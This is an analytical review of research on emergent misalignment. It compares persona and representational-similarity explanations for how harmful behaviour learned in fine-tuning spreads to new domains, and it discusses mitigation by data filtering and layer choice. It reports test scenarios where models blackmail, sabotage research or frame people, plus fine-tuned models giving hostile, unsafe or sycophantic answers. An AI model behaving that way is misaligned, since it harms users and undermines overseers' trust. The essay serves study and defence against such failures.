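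The persona hierarchy resembles a taxonomy in that what the model learns at the top reaches the roles below. But it is not yet a taxonomy, because an angel or an amnesiac isn't a kind of helpful assistant in the way that a robin is a kind of bird. The default persona is more like a very typical member of a category, and typicality alone could explain why behaviours spread more widely from it. A better test for a taxonomy would compare roles at the same distance from the default. If a habit learned as a pirate spread to a burglar more than to a nurse, the model would seem to have an intermediate category of criminals. Zhao and colleagues averaged over the other roles, so their results don't show whether it has one.

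### When developers want good traits to spread

The persona account also implies that training a model on examples of good behaviour should give it other good traits. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to achieve this. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time.

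The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 situations similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to 1 percent. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

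Training worked better with examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the assistant itself had nothing to gain from acting badly. This cut the model's own misbehaviour on the tests to about zero with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) combined with stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

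The persona account explains why the reasons mattered. Many kinds of character would decline to blackmail an engineer, including one that only suspects it is being tested, so declining is weak evidence of which one the assistant has. Careful advice about someone else's dilemma is better evidence of good character. But the advice was also carefully revised, and without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Good advice alone was therefore not enough, and a persona is only one explanation of what the rewriting added. The answers may also have taught principles that apply to both the user's decisions and the model's own.

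Such successes are not yet typical. Lindsey, who helped propose the persona selection model, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with a single Assistant whose traits all change together, but Marks and colleagues instead describe a distribution over personas that also depends on the conversation. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. That makes their account easier to defend, but forecasting with it also requires knowing which persona a new situation will bring out. For example, in Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

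## Whether bad behaviour spreads by similarity to the training data

A model could also carry a bad habit into new situations without taking on a character. On this rival account, fine-tuning changes how the model answers the training prompts, and its answers also change for other prompts that it represents similarly. This applies the inner-product rule to behaviour instead of facts. It predicts that misbehaviour declines gradually as prompts get further from the training examples.

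Training a model on harmless examples tests whether similarity alone can spread bad behaviour, because such examples give the model no bad character to infer. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate for their subject but would be wrong elsewhere. Some answers recommended selecting animals by sex, which is normal in farming. When the researchers asked about gender equality among people, 29 to 51 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6 to 3.4 percent before fine-tuning. Similarly, models trained to recommend keeping research data began to recommend keeping app users' private data.

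The models already represented the two kinds of question similarly before fine-tuning, and training moved both representations in similar directions. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect without removing it, so shared vocabulary wasn't the only cause. But the test questions were written to resemble the training ones, and on the general questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2 percent of the time. Similarity alone can therefore spread a behaviour to a closely matching subject, but it is harder to see how it could lead from training on insecure code to the view that AI should enslave humans.

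### From one feature to its neighbours

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, suggest how it might. A model has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and some of them overlap. Suppose that fine-tuning strengthens a feature for insecure code. It then moves the model's representation h some distance α along that feature's direction:

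Δh ≈ α × d_insecure

The strength of another feature j is the inner product of its direction with h, so it changes by

Δfⱼ = dⱼ · Δh ≈ α × (dⱼ · d_insecure)

If all the feature directions have length 1, a feature whose cosine with the insecure-code feature is 0.2 gains a fifth as much strength as that feature does, and a feature at right angles to it gains nothing. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that insecure code lies close to hostile language because the two occur together in informal online forums, though they don't count how often.

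Researchers tested whether bad behaviour spreads by similarity to the training data by using published sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most associated with insecure code and the 100 most associated with toxic text. They then averaged the cosine similarities between the closest matches in the two sets. In Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity to the toxic features was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. Bad advice about health, careers and law scored 0.25 to 0.28, while good advice scored about 0.05. The toxic features mostly promote swear words, so they are only a rough stand-in for wanting to harm people.

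| Model | Similarity of insecure code to toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 16 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0 |

Similarity correctly ranks the three Gemma models by number of misaligned answers, but a random ranking would be right one time in six. The ranking fails across model families, since Llama has the highest similarity but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. Training on secure code also led Gemma 2 2B to give 56 misaligned answers, more than Llama gave after training on insecure code, even though secure code has low similarity to toxic features.

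Cosine similarities from different models may not be comparable, because the models have different numbers of dimensions and different autoencoders. The measure works better for comparing datasets within one model. In Gemma 2 2B, insecure code was the least similar of the four harmful datasets to toxic features, and it also produced the fewest misaligned answers.

Minegishi and colleagues then used similarity to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code and removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic features. This reduced the number of misaligned answers in Gemma 2 2B from 87 to 57. Removing half at random left 84, and removing examples that a language model judged dangerous left 59. In Gemma 2 9B, the same filter reduced misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them to 53.

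The filter seems to have removed the most damaging examples rather than most of the insecure code. The resulting model predicted insecure code about as well as the model trained on a random half, which suggests that the two were trained on similar amounts of it. But the filter beat the language model's judgement by only two answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They have not yet moved features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes.

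### Distance measured before fine-tuning

A developer would also want to know which prompts a harmful dataset will affect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict this from distance. They used six models and four datasets, consisting of insecure code and bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, in 12 combinations. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its representation of each training prompt at a middle layer and averaged these to find the centre, μ. For a new prompt with representation x, they calculated

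distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

The new prompts were 822 real user requests to chatbots that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The fine-tuned model answered each prompt, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20 and averaged the scores in each group.

After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across the 12 settings, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell from one group to the next most distant. The correlation was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the models had not already been giving more evil answers to the prompts closest to the training data.

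If similarity matters, the format of the training data should matter too, because most test questions are ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions and insecure code as answers to someone asking for help, keeping the content the same. They report that the advice format caused significantly more misalignment than the code format, and that changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. A model that had learned a malicious character should show it in either format, although a harmful number inside a function may be weaker evidence of malice than the same claim made to a worried patient.

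They also questioned whether all harmful datasets push a model in the same direction, as Soligo and colleagues had found for several kinds of bad advice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction learned from medical advice had a cosine of 0.77 with the one learned from financial advice, but was unrelated to the one learned from insecure code, with a cosine of −0.04. Subtracting the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Subtracting the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 percent. This result comes from a single model, but it shows that a correction learned from one dataset can worsen misalignment caused by another.

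Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting the original model to be evil, either by instructing it to behave maliciously or by putting eight evil answers in its prompt. The table shows the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure code data, this time on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

| Source of misbehaviour | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
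|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. However, the average correlation of −0.082 under the evil instruction combines strong correlations in opposite directions. In Olmo, evilness fell with distance as steeply under the instruction as after fine-tuning, even though the instructed model had never trained on insecure code. Part of the correlation, at least in Olmo, may therefore come from the prompts themselves.

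### How good the forecast is

Averaging over groups makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts, because differences unrelated to distance largely cancel out. As a rough illustration, suppose that distance has a correlation of only −0.23 with the evilness of individual answers, and so explains about 5 percent of the variation. If the remaining variation is random, averaging over 20 prompts divides its variance by 20, and the correlation becomes

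−√(0.053 / (0.053 + 0.947/20)) = −0.73

The true figure for single prompts may be higher, but a grouped correlation of −0.73 doesn't mean that distance can predict how a model will answer a particular question.

The researchers also reported each model's best layer, which they could identify only after fine-tuning. This probably exaggerates the result, but the pattern is real because it appeared across many layers. The choice of distance measure matters more. With straight-line distance instead of cosine, the correlation for Gemma trained on insecure code became positive, because its representations vary a lot in length and very little in angle. Someone making a forecast would have to choose the measure beforehand.

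A more serious problem is that prompts differ in how much freedom they give the model. A request for life advice leaves plenty of room for a harmful answer, while a request to translate a sentence leaves little. For the three advice datasets, which make up eight of the 12 settings, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be the most open-ended, so open-endedness may explain the results instead of similarity. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with more room for a coherent but harmful answer produced more misalignment after fine-tuning. The low correlation before fine-tuning doesn't rule out this explanation, because the freedom to give harmful advice matters little until a model is likely to give it. But prompts closer to insecure code did not tend to be more open-ended, so the four insecure-code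 settings are the best evidence that similarity matters.

Distance also fails when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Li and colleagues added random word fragments to the end of eight questions, and separately paraphrased them. Adding fragments could change the evilness of the answers enormously, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points depending on the model. Yet the correlation between evilness and distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. The researchers did better by fitting a direction v and scoring each version of a question by

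(x − μ) · v

These scores correlated with evilness at 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting v required measuring the evilness of the fine-tuned model's answers to other prompts, so a developer would need to fine-tune and test the model before computing the scores. Plain distance can be computed without measuring evilness, but it distinguishes kinds of prompt much better than versions of the same prompt.

### A reply from the persona account

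Defenders of the persona account can accept that misbehaviour declines with distance from the training data. If the persona depends on the conversation, as Marks and colleagues allow, a malicious persona learned from bad medical advice should appear most often in conversations that resemble requests for medical advice. Misbehaviour would then decline with distance because the persona appears less often, though the persona would still determine what the model does when it appears. The comparison with prompting would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because an evil instruction applies equally to every conversation and fine-tuning may not.

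Similarity also has difficulty explaining why training on insecure code led to broad misalignment only when users hadn't asked for it. Training should have strengthened the features of insecure code whether or not they had asked. Spillover could still account for the difference if asking for insecure code to use in a class activates other features, which change what the model has to learn. That is plausible, but predicting the result would require identifying those features before fine-tuning.

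The experiment with harmless data also supports the persona account. Training on advice about breeding animals changed the model's answers almost only on questions about people that closely resembled the advice, while training on bad medical advice changes answers to many kinds of questions. This difference is expected if broad misalignment requires evidence of a bad character in the training data, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

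Evidence of a shared mechanism is harder to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training moved three separate models in nearly the same direction. The changes scored 0.90 on an index of how much they had in common, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Training on financial data also increased misalignment on medical questions, and training on medical data increased it on financial questions, though by less. But Li and colleagues found that the medical and financial advice datasets were close together, as were the three kinds of advice for which Haseeb and Tahir found shared attention heads. A common format could therefore explain these results just as well as a common persona, so a better test would include insecure code.

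Both accounts also need to predict what kind of misbehaviour will appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could behave very differently. A single score for evilness therefore can't show whether a model has become deceptive or merely reckless.

### Which questions are vulnerable, and which similarity counts

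Zhang and colleagues predicted a fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores without using the training data. They took the model's representation of each test question before fine-tuning and measured how strongly it pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression from these measurements to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and used it to predict the scores on others. The regression explained 22 to 52 percent of the variation.

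This shows that some questions are more vulnerable than others, and that a model's activity before fine-tuning can be used to identify them. The regression was fitted to scores collected after fine-tuning, however, so the result is only partly a forecast. It also doesn't show that the vulnerable questions are similar to the training data, since they may just be the ones that allow harmful answers.

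In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test question's representation lay along the main directions in which the training questions varied. At layer 32, this overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in how closely the test question's later shift matched the shifts of the training questions, compared with about 3 percent for random directions. At the last layer, the overlap explained only 26 percent. Earlier similarity can therefore predict which representations will move together, at least in the middle layers of the Qwen models tested, but they did not use the overlap to predict the answers.

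Measuring similarity before training matters because watching a model's representations during training may not show whether it is becoming more or less aligned. *An Emergent Mirage* found that representations drifted back and forth in both cases.

Anyone predicting where bad behaviour will spread must also choose which kind of similarity to use. A request to summarize a medical article shares a topic with a request for medical advice and a task with a request to summarize a financial article. To separate the effects of topic and task, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers in 12 combinations of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic, so predictions based on topic alone would often be wrong. Training on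 either advice or tutoring also strongly affected the other, perhaps because both can tell the user what to do.

The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language where no answer was harmful. Each prompt was a sequence of steps, and each task had two valid answers, such as repeating the last step or repeating the first. They trained a small model to give one answer, which they called aligned, and then fine-tuned it to give the other on a single topic. The new answer spread to other topics, mostly within the same task. The model had no malice to infer, so similarity and shared computation must be enough to produce some spread.

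In this setting, Askin and colleagues also found that the new answer spread more widely to other topics when the model had learned the task well. This may be partly because well-learned tasks are easier to retrain in the first topic, and the trend was weaker after the researchers adjusted for this. They suggest that the model uses the same computation in every topic for a task it has learned well, so changing it in one topic affects the others. Developers could measure a model's accuracy on a task before fine-tuning and might use it to predict how widely a change will spread, but the evidence comes from only six artificial tasks.

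Pre-training mattered most for difficult tasks. When the researchers increased the share of "misaligned" answers in pre-training from 32.5 to 100 percent, the spread of bad behaviour on the hardest task rose from about 7 to 15 percent. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

### A line between trained and untrained domains

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues looked for a pattern in how much a behaviour spreads from one domain to another. They fine-tuned five models many times, varying the learning rate, amount of data and other settings. Some models learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others learned to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about medicine or law. The researchers then measured the same behaviour in other domains, such as cooking, home repair and finance.

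For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. The intercept α sets how common the behaviour is in the other domain when its rate in the trained domain is 50 percent, and the slope β sets how steeply the other domain's rate rises with the trained domain's. If α is −0.6 and β is 0.63, for example, a rate of 90 percent in the trained domain gives 0.63 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.21, which corresponds to a rate of 58 percent in the other domain.

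The line explained at least 90 percent of the variation in all 14 main comparisons, even though each combined models from different families. Learning rate, training time and *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, mostly moved models along the line without changing it. By adjusting these settings, a developer can make unsafe medical advice spread less to home repair only by making the model learn it less well in medicine.

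To test whether the line holds for new models, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 67 percent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 percent for agreeing with mistaken beliefs, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. But in seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average, so a line that fits several models can still be wrong about the next one.

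### Training only some of the layers

The researchers could change the slope by training only three consecutive layers. For unsafe advice, training the last three gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains. From medicine to home repair, the slopes were 0.37 and 0.63. With the same invented intercept of −0.6 for both, these slopes would give the following rates:

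| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe home repair advice, first layers trained | Unsafe home repair advice, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 90% | 58% | 45% |

A shallower slope reduces spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Similarly, in the real comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate of the behaviour in other domains by a median of only 2 points across all pairs of runs with nearly equal rates in the trained domain, but by 28 points among the pairs where that trained-domain rate was at least 50 percent.

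It is unclear why slopes are steeper for earlier layers. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slopes under steering did not change consistently with depth. In one model, the researchers also found steeper slopes for earlier layers when they trained it to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, which suggests that the effect of depth isn't specific to bad behaviour or to personas.

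*Sycophancy*, or agreeing with mistaken beliefs, was different. It was about as common in other domains as in the trained one, and the choice of layers had little effect. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes so easily that a model treats the other domains as if it had trained on them. The format may be part of the reason. In the sample training questions on both medicine and law, users give their names and then state a mistaken belief. If the other domains use the same format, only the topic changes, and Askin and colleagues found that topic matters less than task. But a general disposition to please the user would also predict equal rates, so the result is consistent with both similarity and personas.

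### Whether the slope is predictable in advance

The line predicts behaviour in one domain from behaviour in another, but it doesn't predict either from the original model. A developer needs a set of fine-tuned models to fit the line for each pair of domains, and must then fine-tune the new model and measure its rate in the trained domain. Mukherjee and colleagues don't predict the slope or the intercept from any measurement of a model's representations before fine-tuning. Developers do know in advance which layers they will train, and for unsafe advice this usually predicts whether the slope will be steeper or shallower. But the choice of layers is part of the training method and isn't evidence about the model's categories.

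The distance used by Li and colleagues might predict the slope. To test this, researchers could measure how far apart a model represents questions about medicine, cooking and home repair, and check whether closer pairs have steeper lines. They would also need to compare pairs that share a topic with pairs that share a task. Since models from different families follow roughly the same lines, a measurement from one model might work for others. However, the slope may depend mainly on the questions themselves, in which case comparing their wording might predict it just as well as comparing a model's representations of them.
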